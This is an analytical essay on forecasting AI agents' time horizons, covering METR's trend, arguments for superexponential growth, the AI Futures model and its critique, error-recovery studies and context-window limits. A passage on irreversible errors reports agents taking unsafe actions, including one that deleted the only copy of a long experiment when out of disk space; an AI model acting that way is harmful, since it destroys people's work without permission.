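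If an agent has a constant one-in-a-million chance of ruining a task in each hour of human task time, its 50% horizon is about 693,000 hours, or nearly 350 working years. No constant error rate above zero would make the horizon infinite. A hazard that falls over the course of a task would do so only if it fell fast enough. In Ududec's terms, the surprisal of all the steps in an endless task must add up to no more than 0.69. The constant-hazard, Weibull and hardest-subtask curves all fail to meet this condition, because their success rates approach zero as tasks lengthen. If future agents follow any of these curves, their horizons can grow enormously but will remain finite.

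Lifland called this the main reason to doubt that the trend will reach infinity. Yet he also found it hard to believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would succeed only once in ten million tries at tasks of some very great length. He later tried a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times faster than normal, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If they can recognise a success, and each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, their chance of at least one success is

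$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

This is above 80% whenever *p* is above about 1.6%. A superintelligent AI might be more like programmers sped up a million times, in which case *p* would only need to be above about 1.6 in a million. The exercise made Lifland more inclined to expect infinite horizons.

However, *p* may keep falling as tasks get longer, in which case extra attempts only postpone the failure. How long they postpone it depends on people's success rates at very long tasks, which nobody has data on, so estimates differ widely. Hamilton's Weibull curve for people, with *κ* at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, gives an 80% horizon of about two working years for a million attempts. A logistic curve with the slope that Hilton reported for people gives more than ten million working years for the same number of attempts, which is still finite.

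Another problem is that METR's human times come only from successful attempts, which for very long tasks can leave out nearly everyone who tried. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but so many others had failed that it would be odd to say mathematicians can prove it in seven years. An AI that succeeded on half of all tasks that took successful people ten years might already be better than any human expert, in which case it would be an AGI with a finite horizon.

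In a milder case from METR's own data, an AI that exactly matched the human professionals METR tested would have a 50% horizon of only an hour and a half. That figure probably understates what people can do, because METR found that the professionals often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Still, an AI could match people without having an infinite horizon, which requires succeeding at least half the time on tasks of every length.

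When a commenter pressed him on this, Kokotajlo conceded that the result depends on the definition of the horizon. If the horizon is the length of the longest tasks on which an AI does at least as well as professionals, an AI that is better than people at everything has an infinite horizon by definition. But METR defines the horizon as the length of task an AI can do at a fixed success rate, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could logically grow for a billion years without becoming infinite.

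The AI Futures group has moved between these positions. In the forecast it published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, the group wrote that it wasn't clear whether AI would ever reach an infinite horizon under METR's definition. Lifland later thought it probably would if the test tasks had no flaws, a condition that matters because longer tasks are more likely to contain an ambiguity or a bug that makes them impossible. By December 2025 the group was using a definition relative to people, with two added conditions. The AI must finish as fast as the median person at the company who does similar work, and its share of the available computing power must be no larger than the share of human programmers the task would occupy.

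These conditions make an infinite horizon more plausible, because an AI that is better than people at organising long work might have more time to spare on longer tasks. Good and bad luck also tend to cancel out over a long project. Lifland thinks a superhuman AI's success rate would probably rise with task length or level off above 80%, but he gives some weight to it continuing to fall towards zero.

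The answer depends partly on why agents fail. If they fail at long tasks because some part is too hard, and the tasks people can do have a maximum difficulty, then an AI that can handle that difficulty can do all of them. If agents fail because of random mistakes that they can't undo, the horizon stays finite however clever the AI is. METR's longer tasks have both more steps and harder ones, so we can't tell from the trend in its data which kind of failure will ultimately remain.

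### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

Kokotajlo's second argument applies at task lengths far short of infinity. He reasoned that if an AI can do tasks only up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that starts to matter at about that length. People have only a finite number of skills that AIs lack. He pictured sorting these skills by the task length at which each becomes important, with a great many at short lengths, fewer at medium lengths, and very few at long lengths, until none are left at around a few years. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks would therefore take far fewer new skills than going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks.

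The argument is easier to test as a formula. Let *s_k* be the number of missing skills that an AI must learn for its *k*-th doubling, and *r* the number it learns per month:

$$\text{months for doubling } k = \frac{s_k}{r}$$

The trend is straight if *s_k* and *r* are both constant. If *s_k* shrinks while *r* stays constant, each doubling takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on both of these conditions, and either could fail without the other.

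Suppose that the first doubling takes *D* months and that each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before. The first *n* doublings then take

$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

When *d* is below 1, *dⁿ* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total time never exceeds *D*/(1 − *d*). If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours.

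| Time horizon reached | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each 10% shorter than the last | Each 10% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 working year | 7 | 28 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| About 130 working years | 14 | 56 months | 31 months | 112 months |
| About 17,000 working years | 21 | 84 months | 36 months | 256 months |
| No upper limit | infinitely many | never | 40 months | never |

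If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the trend reaches tasks of a working year only seven months sooner than a straight trend would. Whether the doubling time starts at four months or seven matters much more, since the seven doublings needed would take 28 months at a steady four months each and 49 months at seven. The curve makes its largest difference at task lengths far beyond anything METR has tested. If each doubling were 20% shorter instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 20 months instead of 40. METR declined to forecast from a superexponential trend in its original paper partly because it had only prior belief to go on when choosing between 10% and 20%, as one of the paper's authors explained to Kokotajlo.

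No real process is likely to follow this formula to the end, since after 21 doublings the next would take less than two weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses a related case, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. If each generation needs some minimum time to produce the next, growth accelerates for a while and then settles into a new, much faster exponential. A clean superexponential curve can fit only the middle part of this path. The parallel isn't exact, because a horizon defined relative to people can become infinite without the AI improving infinitely fast. But the analysis is still a good reason to use the formula for the next several doublings and to distrust the date at which it reaches infinity.

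### Hilton's chess reply

Lifland's case for a shrinking *s_k* begins with his own experience of programming. A ten-hour task often involves much more planning, more investigation of subtle bugs and more correction of mistakes than a one-hour task. But he thinks someone who could keep making progress on a coding project for a million years would not need any new skill of this kind to continue for ten million.

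Hilton doubts that people have a meta-skill, a general skill that serves projects of any length. A project needing ten million years of human labour could be harder than ten projects of a million years each, because someone has to combine the ten intricate results into one. He also thinks the argument for a meta-skill would have failed in chess, where a 100-point lead in Elo rating means an expected score of about 64% at any level. If general skills such as tactical ability made later progress easier, going from 3400 to 3500 should require fewer new skills than going from 2400 to 2500, but Hilton says this has not been the case.

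In Hilton's account of task difficulty, the logarithm of a model's time horizon works like an Elo rating, so each doubling of the time horizon adds a fixed number of rating points. A straight trend in time horizons then means a steady gain in points per year.

Lifland replied that the analogy uses the wrong part of the scale. A rating of 3400 is far above any human player and may be close to the limit of how well chess can be played, but the dispute about AI is over progress up to the level of the best people. Top human players are rated about 2800, so he would compare going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks to a gain of about 100 points. Going from million-year to ten-million-year tasks would be more like moving from 2799.99 to 2799.991.

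This answers the analogy only if the horizon measures how close the AI is to human ability. On such a scale, the last steps before parity are tiny by definition, and the horizon rises steeply as the AI passes them. Hilton's analogy is about how much ability the AI has to gain, which needn't follow the same pattern. Neither of them has shown how much more ability month-long work requires than week-long work, which matters more for the next few years than anything about million-year tasks.

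In December 2025 Lifland restated the argument in a form that doesn't require the list of skills to run out. People work through a long project by breaking it into parts, attempting one, and then moving on, trying again or changing the plan. Lifland calls the skills needed for this long-horizon agency skills, and contrasts them with the specialised knowledge needed for most very short tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes better agency skills. These skills have more in common with each other than separate pieces of knowledge do, so improving one should help with many tasks at once and speed up progress.

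Part of Lifland's evidence counts against Kokotajlo's picture of a thinning tail. Lifland thinks that going from a one-month project to a four-month project adds more planning and error correction than going from a one-hour task to a four-hour task. If so, the demand for these skills is still growing at lengths of several months. Later doublings would then be quicker only if AI learned to plan and correct itself much more easily than it learns facts. Language models came to know a great deal long before they could manage a project, which gives some reason to doubt that.

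### Would AI learn the later skills as quickly?

In Kokotajlo's list, an AI either has a skill or lacks it. One commenter objected that an AI may have many skills at half the human level and improve them gradually, to 60%, 70% and eventually well beyond 100%. Kokotajlo agreed that skills come in degrees but didn't think this changed much.

Where a single error ruins a task, an agent can go from 100-step tasks to 200-step tasks and then to 400-step tasks by improving one skill, accuracy. Each further doubling requires still greater accuracy. A finite number of skills therefore doesn't imply a finite number of improvements, and the improvements needed per doubling might not shrink at all.

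The later skills may also take longer to learn. If each doubling needs 10% fewer new skills but each skill takes 11% longer to acquire, the two effects cancel and the trend stays straight. One reason to expect slower learning is that an AI in training gets feedback half as often on tasks that are twice as long. Hilton therefore expects doubling its horizon to take about twice the compute, which would also give a straight trend if developers' compute grows exponentially. Another reason is that written examples become scarcer as tasks lengthen. titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, suspects that an amateur could do many week-long programming jobs by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

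On the other side, METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that training a model to act, after its initial training on text, may use compute more efficiently than the initial training does as horizons lengthen. METR thought such training would more likely than not steepen the 2019–2024 trend, but warned that the early gains could be a one-time boost. Even if the gains lasted, the trend would be steeper but still straight unless efficiency kept improving with every doubling.

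Human careers seem to support Kokotajlo's argument. Some employers give candidates a week-long work trial before hiring them for years, which makes sense only if people who do well for a week tend to keep doing well. But another forecaster, who finds superexponential growth fairly plausible, noted that this relationship is much weaker for AI. AI systems can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. Their scores on short intelligence tests also say little about their economic usefulness, although people's scores are somewhat related to their careers.

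One explanation is that a trial tests a sample of skills that usually occur together in people. A candidate who can write a good program in a week has probably also learned to remember what a colleague said last month and to notice when a plan is failing. An AI can have the programming skill without the other two. The missing skills might then start to matter at the task lengths where Kokotajlo expects few new skills to be needed, and the *s_k* that fits people would be of little use for forecasting AI.

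METR's day-long tasks resemble work trials more than an ordinary day's work, so AI might reach a horizon of several months on its suite before it could do a real week's work. The same forecaster finds it plausible that an AI that could do weeks of real work would need only slight changes to do years of it, perhaps by joining many shorter tasks together. Even if that is right, the trend may speed up at a much longer horizon on METR's scale than "week-long tasks" suggests.

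### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project quantified these arguments in a model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company that builds advanced AI. A later milestone is superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

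The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" corresponds to *d* in the formula for *T_n*. If the first doubling requires a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute (the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms), the second requires *d* times that number, the third *d*² times, and so on. If effective compute grows exponentially, the trend is straight when *d* is 1, bends upwards when *d* is below 1, and bends downwards when *d* is above 1.

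The April 2025 forecast gave superexponential growth a weight of 45%, with *d* at 0.9. In the new model, Lifland's median for *d* is 0.92. He chose it mostly by judgement, estimating how hard the doublings would be at various lengths without looking at what his estimates implied for the formula. They implied that the formula makes doublings get easier too soon, at short horizons. His intuition is that the trend's upward curve becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple.

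The table shows what happens when *d* is changed to 1 and the other parameters stay the same. The two superintelligence forecasts come from a LessWrong user who experimented with the public version of the model.

| Parameters used | Milestone | Superexponential trend | Straight trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2034 |
| The model's defaults (*d* = 0.92) | Superintelligence | July 2034 | after 2045 |
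| Set chosen to match a 2027 scenario (*d* = 0.85) | Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2034 |

Kokotajlo also tried a straight trend with the recent doubling time of about four months, which gave an Automated Coder in 2030. If that pace lasts, his forecast depends much less on the trend curving upward. The curve makes a large difference mainly if growth returns to something like the older rate.

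METR has criticised this sensitivity. In January 2026 it called the infinite-horizon argument a good one, but noted that there is little data on how sharply future growth will curve, and that the parameter for this curve can by itself move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival between 2028 and 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives almost the same range, 2028 to 2049. Its author didn't endorse making a forecast depend so heavily on the time horizon, and built a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33.

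The choice of *d* also affects how much other disagreements matter. In the 2025 forecast, one author thought that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of about a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. Starting from an 80% horizon of 16 hours, a straight trend with four-month doublings would reach these two thresholds 25 months apart. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the gap would be only 13 months. If the curve is steep enough, the horizon required for full automation hardly matters. Kokotajlo recognizes that if he adopted a straight trend, he would also have to reconsider what horizon an Automated Coder needs, because he would be interpreting the measure differently.

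### titotal's critique and the authors' response

In June 2025 titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecast's original calculation started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, with each later doubling 10% shorter. The calculated horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and for later dates the formula gives meaningless complex numbers. The 10% reduction, *d*, was among the most influential quantities in the forecast, but *AI 2027* gave it a single value with no range of uncertainty.

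titotal's most striking objection was that the date of infinity, *D*/(1 − *d*), doesn't depend on the current horizon at all. An AI that could do only nanosecond tasks today would reach infinity on the same day as one that could do hour-long tasks. A Reddit user had tested this by lowering the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder was still only 2035.

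The December 2025 reply was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the calendar. This removes the absurd result. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each is 10% shorter than the one before and the doubling after 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the earliest would take some 16 years and all 36 about 160 years. But the reply also implies that past doublings took longer the earlier they came, in the same regular way.

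When titotal ran the original model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI assistance, which makes no sense. The model's superexponential version also fitted METR's earlier time horizons poorly. The model's developers traced much of this to a mistake in calculating AI's contribution to research. After the correction, the superexponential version fitted the past much better and the exponential one worse. The developers admitted that this was partly luck, because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing. A good fit would have proved little anyway, since titotal drew two curves that matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

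The authors paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Correcting these, along with errors found by another critic and a few the authors found themselves, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors also accepted that their original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped and poorly presented.

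They moved further from titotal on the curve, saying they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. They based this on the infinite-horizon and agency arguments, not on the recent speed-up. They also defended using such models, arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, but it doesn't support any particular value of *d*. Correcting the errors made the forecast more consistent, but its most influential assumption is still as much of a guess as before.

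In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend on theoretical grounds, but he also asks whether it would be better to assume that each year has some chance of bringing a new kind of AI that changes the slope. Under that assumption, the trend could stay straight for years and then bend when a specific ability arrived.

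## Could better error recovery speed up the trend?

Error recovery means noticing a mistake and repairing it before it ruins the task. The argument for it is simpler than for the other specific abilities that might speed up the trend: one unrepaired mistake can end a long task, and agents still fail to recover from most of their mistakes.

Recovering from an error has several parts. Suppose an agent writes a wrong file path at step 40 and a program crashes at step 90. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, trace the crash back to the path, and undo the damage, including any bad output from the steps in between. It also has to know which parts of the task are finished so that it can carry on without starting again.

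### How repair lengthens the horizon

Suppose an agent makes an error on a share *ε* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those errors at no cost. Only unrepaired errors are fatal, so the chance of a fatal error per step falls from *ε* to *ε*(1 − *r*), and the horizon in steps becomes

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon(1-r)}$$

Repairing errors therefore multiplies the horizon by 1/(1 − *r*). The table uses an error rate of 1% per step. Its last column shows the gain as months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

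| Share of errors repaired | 50% horizon | Gain | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 steps | none | none |
| 30% | 99 steps | 1.4× | 2 months |
| 50% | 138 steps | 2× | 4 months |
| 90% | 693 steps | 10× | 13 months |
| 99% | 6,931 steps | 100× | 27 months |

An agent that can't repair its mistakes would need to get 99.99% of its steps right at the first attempt to match the bottom row. With recovery, an agent can do the same work while still slipping once in a hundred steps. Recovery should also help with any task that agents fail because of slips, which makes it the strongest candidate for an unlock. The gains grow as *r* rises. Raising *r* from 0 to 9% lengthens the horizon by a tenth, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the horizon by ten.

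As long as *r* is below 1, some errors go unrepaired, so the horizon stays finite. Even an agent that repairs 99% of its errors would complete fewer than 1% of 50,000-step tasks.

A high *r* requires every part of recovery to work. If an agent notices 90% of its errors, locates 90% of those and undoes 90% of those it locates, it repairs 73% overall. Its horizon then grows 3.7 times, instead of the ten times it would grow if the agent repaired 90%. An agent that notices only half of its errors can at most double its horizon, however well it locates and undoes them. Repair can also introduce errors: if the agent that repairs 90% of its errors also spoils one correct step in 400 by "fixing" it, its horizon drops from 693 steps to about 200.

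An agent can recover from errors in fewer steps if it knows which work is already finished. Suppose a task has 700 steps, and the agent makes an error on 1% of them but notices every error at once. It needs about 113,000 steps on average if it has to start again after each error, but only about 740 if it can return to the last sound checkpoint, with checkpoints ten steps apart.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

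The formula treats errors as independent, but Sinha and colleagues found that one mistake can make the next more likely. They wanted to test only how reliably a model executes a plan it already has. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Since the model was given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the list of words), nearly all failures had to come from execution.

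In the first experiment, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones could do a single step just as well. Models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total.

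Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Making models larger removed most of the decline caused by longer histories, but it didn't fix self-conditioning.

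Step-by-step reasoning kept earlier mistakes from making Qwen3 models less accurate. At turn 100, models that reasoned before answering were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the influence of old mistakes without correcting any.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested failed beyond about six. With it, the leading models of 2025 managed the following at 80% accuracy:

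| Model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Asking models to check themselves worked less well. When prompted to recalculate the whole total before each turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first. But the extra text soon filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Hiding all but the latest turns helped more, because it removed old mistakes from view, but this works only if the latest turns contain everything the model needs.

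The experiment doesn't measure recovery directly, because it counts a run as failed after one wrong total. But it suggests that repair helps a model that self-conditions by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), since repairing an error also removes a cause of later ones. Today's leading agents use reasoning models, so they may already have most of that benefit.

### What changed between GPT-4 and o1

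*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* provides an early record of real agents' failures. METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and assigned each failure one main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 |
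| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often repeated the same failing command, while o1 rarely did. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too soon, which includes handing in an answer without checking it. In these cases, o1 often stopped with an error it could have found.

The fall from 12 to 2 is too large to explain by chance, but better models may not fully explain it either. METR ran o1 with a different scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. At each step, o1's scaffold had the model propose six actions, three of which ignored the current plan, and then carried out the one the model rated highest. This could break a loop even if o1 was no better at recognising one. The two models' failures also came from different tasks, because o1 succeeded at more of the easy ones.

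Turning all of GPT-4's repeated-action failures into successes would have removed 39% of its failures and, by the formula above, made its horizon 1.6 times as long, a gain of 0.7 doublings. The horizon of o1 was about 39 minutes, roughly three doublings above that of the first GPT-4. So even this much improvement in recovery would account for only about a quarter of the progress between the two models, and the trend line already includes it.

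### How often agents recover now

Later agents still fail to recover from most of their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and AI judges then read the agent's later reasoning for signs that it had noticed the mistake.

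After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. They usually noticed a mistake because an error message had appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

The 30.5% figure is only a rough guide to *r*. It is too low if agents repaired the first mistake and then failed because of another, and too high if some mistakes didn't affect the final test. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery and noticing results directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. If *r* is 30.5%, raising it to 50% would multiply the horizon by 1.4, equal to two months of progress at the recent pace. Raising it to 90% would multiply the horizon by seven, equal to 11 months of progress.

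Errors came in clusters. In software engineering, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% wrong after an incorrect one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering may only mean that weak agents and difficult stretches produce several errors in a row. But a mistake in a real task can also leave behind a damaged file or a wrong setting, and reasoning afresh at each step won't fix that. Agents did often return to sensible actions after an error, but they were working from a bad starting point, and 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

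Evidence of a mistake is often available before a task fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the bad result. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to recover. It does suggest that better use of existing information could prevent many failures.

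Not all failures come from one mistake that an agent could have undone. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, which went wrong gradually. When there was a first mistake, it was most often a reasoning or planning error. An agent that misunderstands the problem may not have a better approach to try after backtracking.

### Can training teach agents to recover?

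An obvious way to teach error recovery is to show a model examples of mistakes followed by corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks. Models that caught an error often repeated it in the correction. The artificial errors differed from the models' own errors, and the skill carried over poorly from one to the other.

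Training on a model's own failures has worked better. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, let Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, attempt command-line tasks and saved the state of the computer whenever it failed. A stronger model then continued from those states, and its successful repairs became training examples for the small one. The small model was then trained with reinforcement learning. It made 16 separate attempts to recover from the same failed state, and training adjusted it according to which attempts completed the task.

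| Training | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 20.2% |
| Examples of recovery only | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery attempts | 34.8% |

Adding recovery attempts to standard reinforcement learning raised the benchmark score by 6.8 points. If all the benchmark's tasks were the same length, that gain would correspond to a horizon 1.2 times as long with a constant hazard, or 1.4 times as long with Hamilton's Weibull curve at *κ* = 0.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, this equals one or two months of progress.

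Some of the improvement over the original model probably has little to do with recovery, because the trained model also gained 20 points on a mathematics competition, which involves no computer to repair. During recovery training, the model was told in its prompt that its previous attempt had failed, so it could learn to diagnose and undo failures without learning to notice them. After training, it still recovered from no more than 32% of errors in each of four categories: planning, implementation, checking, and managing time and resources. Its recovery rate was higher only for wrong use of tools.

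A separate model could spot the mistakes instead. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best score for picking the exact step was 27% on software runs and 32% on computer-use runs, and about half if answers within three steps counted. False alarms were also common. About two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 called failures were actually correct.

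Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, did better after training on the annotated runs. Using it to choose the best of several complete attempts at each task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. With a constant hazard, the horizon would be about 1.9 times as long in the first case and 1.1 times in the second. Most of the runs Scout was trained on came from command-line tasks, where the gain was larger. Choosing between finished attempts also differs from repairing one. It multiplies the computation a long task needs, and it can't help if every attempt fails.

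### When no test signals the error

Most of the encouraging results come from programming, where the computer often reports mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time. Failing tests prompted them to fix it, and passing tests confirmed the fix. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, which the researchers attribute to poorer feedback. That is plausible, but they compared different benchmarks rather than varying the feedback on the same tasks, so mistakes in the computer-use tasks may have been harder to fix.

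*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) argues that a coding agent can learn from compilers and tests what kind of repair is needed, whereas in many other tasks an agent learns only that something failed. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. METR found in 2025 that agents struggled when checking an answer was costly. This was true of two of the hardest tasks for their length, which required guessing a hidden mathematical function and testing each guess.

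Errors that produce no clear signal limit how high *r* can go. Suppose an agent repairs every error that tests reveal, plus the one in seven of the rest that it now notices unaided. Its horizon would be 5.8 times as long as with no repair if tests reveal 80% of its errors, but only 1.5 times as long if they reveal 20%. Better recovery could therefore bend METR's trend upward, because that trend comes from tasks with clear success criteria, while helping much less in work such as strategy or research design, where a bad decision may look fine for months.

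Agents also make some errors that they can't undo. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Such actions are too rare in these runs to limit the horizon much, but an agent working for months on live systems would have more chances to take one.

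### Sudden or gradual?

Error recovery has improved gradually so far. METR described models as becoming steadily more robust to their mistakes, and more clearly able to change course from GPT-4o onwards. Xie and colleagues' training raised recovery rates for every type of error, but most errors still went unrepaired. Ord notes that the shape of the success curve has changed little as models improved, with *κ* staying near 0.6, although *κ* is a poor measure of recovery.

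Gradual improvement in error recovery could still bend the trend upward, because the same gain in *r* lengthens the horizon more when *r* is already high. If *r* rose by ten percentage points a year, going from 30% to 40% would lengthen the horizon by 17%, while going from 80% to 90% would double it. But if the unrepaired share, 1 − *r*, falls by a constant percentage each year, as error rates usually do, recovery adds the same number of doublings every year and the trend stays straight.

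Better recovery would bend the line upwards only if the share of errors left unrepaired started falling faster than before. Testing this would require measuring *r* for successive models on the same tasks, which none of these studies does.

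## Could memory and learning on the job speed up the trend?

To repair a mistake, an agent has to know what it did earlier, perhaps weeks ago on a long project. A human worker remembers the gist and has usually become better at the job in the meantime. Today's agents have only the text in their context window to work from, and the model's weights, the numbers that hold its knowledge and skills, stay fixed after release. Some researchers think continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience during use, would let agents do far longer tasks than the trend predicts.

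### What fits in a context window

Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 overview from the AI news site Transformer, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about the length of 25 novels.

That much text covers little work experience. If a person reads and thinks through 40,000 tokens a day, that adds up to 1.2 million tokens in a month, about 7 million in six months and 44 million in three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, that many employees are said to need six months before they are worth their cost. A single hour of video takes about a million tokens.

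Long windows also need a lot of fast memory. For each token, the model stores a set of numbers, called the key-value cache, that later tokens use to refer back to it. Patel gives the size as 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. At that rate, six months of work would fill 2.3 terabytes, some 16 times the size of the model itself. Newer designs compress the cache. In the standard design, the amount of calculation also grows quickly, because each new token is compared with all the earlier ones. For *N* tokens, the number of comparisons is

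$$1+2+\dots+N \approx \frac{N^2}{2}$$

A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

When a session ends, the model keeps nothing from it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up saved text. Praise or correction during a chat doesn't change the model's weights.

### Accuracy falls as the window fills

Models often fail to use information in their context window. NoLiMa, a benchmark from February 2025, tests whether a model can find a relevant sentence in a long text when the question shares no key words with it. For example, the model might have to work out who has been to Paris from a sentence about someone who lives beside the Eiffel Tower. Developers claimed that all 12 models in the original test could handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. The accuracy of GPT-4o,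 one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Small models still had the problem in November 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests a correction that uses the question to adjust how a model tracks the positions of words. The table gives accuracy on NoLiMa.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
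| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 56.5% | 54.9% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected | 38.0% | 33.2% | 20.9% | 8.3% |

The correction helps at every length, but Qwen2.5-7B still loses about half its accuracy between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On a more ordinary question-answering test, the uncorrected models lost only about ten percentage points over the same range. Length seems to hurt accuracy most when a model has to work out which passage matters. The leading models are far larger than these two, so their losses may be much smaller.

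The kind of surrounding text also matters. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the relevant passage and varied the text that came with it. Passages that a search had picked out as similar to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than random passages did, and the gap widened as more were added. A long project contains a lot of similar material, such as old drafts, abandoned plans and several versions of the same file. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) claims that length itself does harm, even when the model finds everything it needs.

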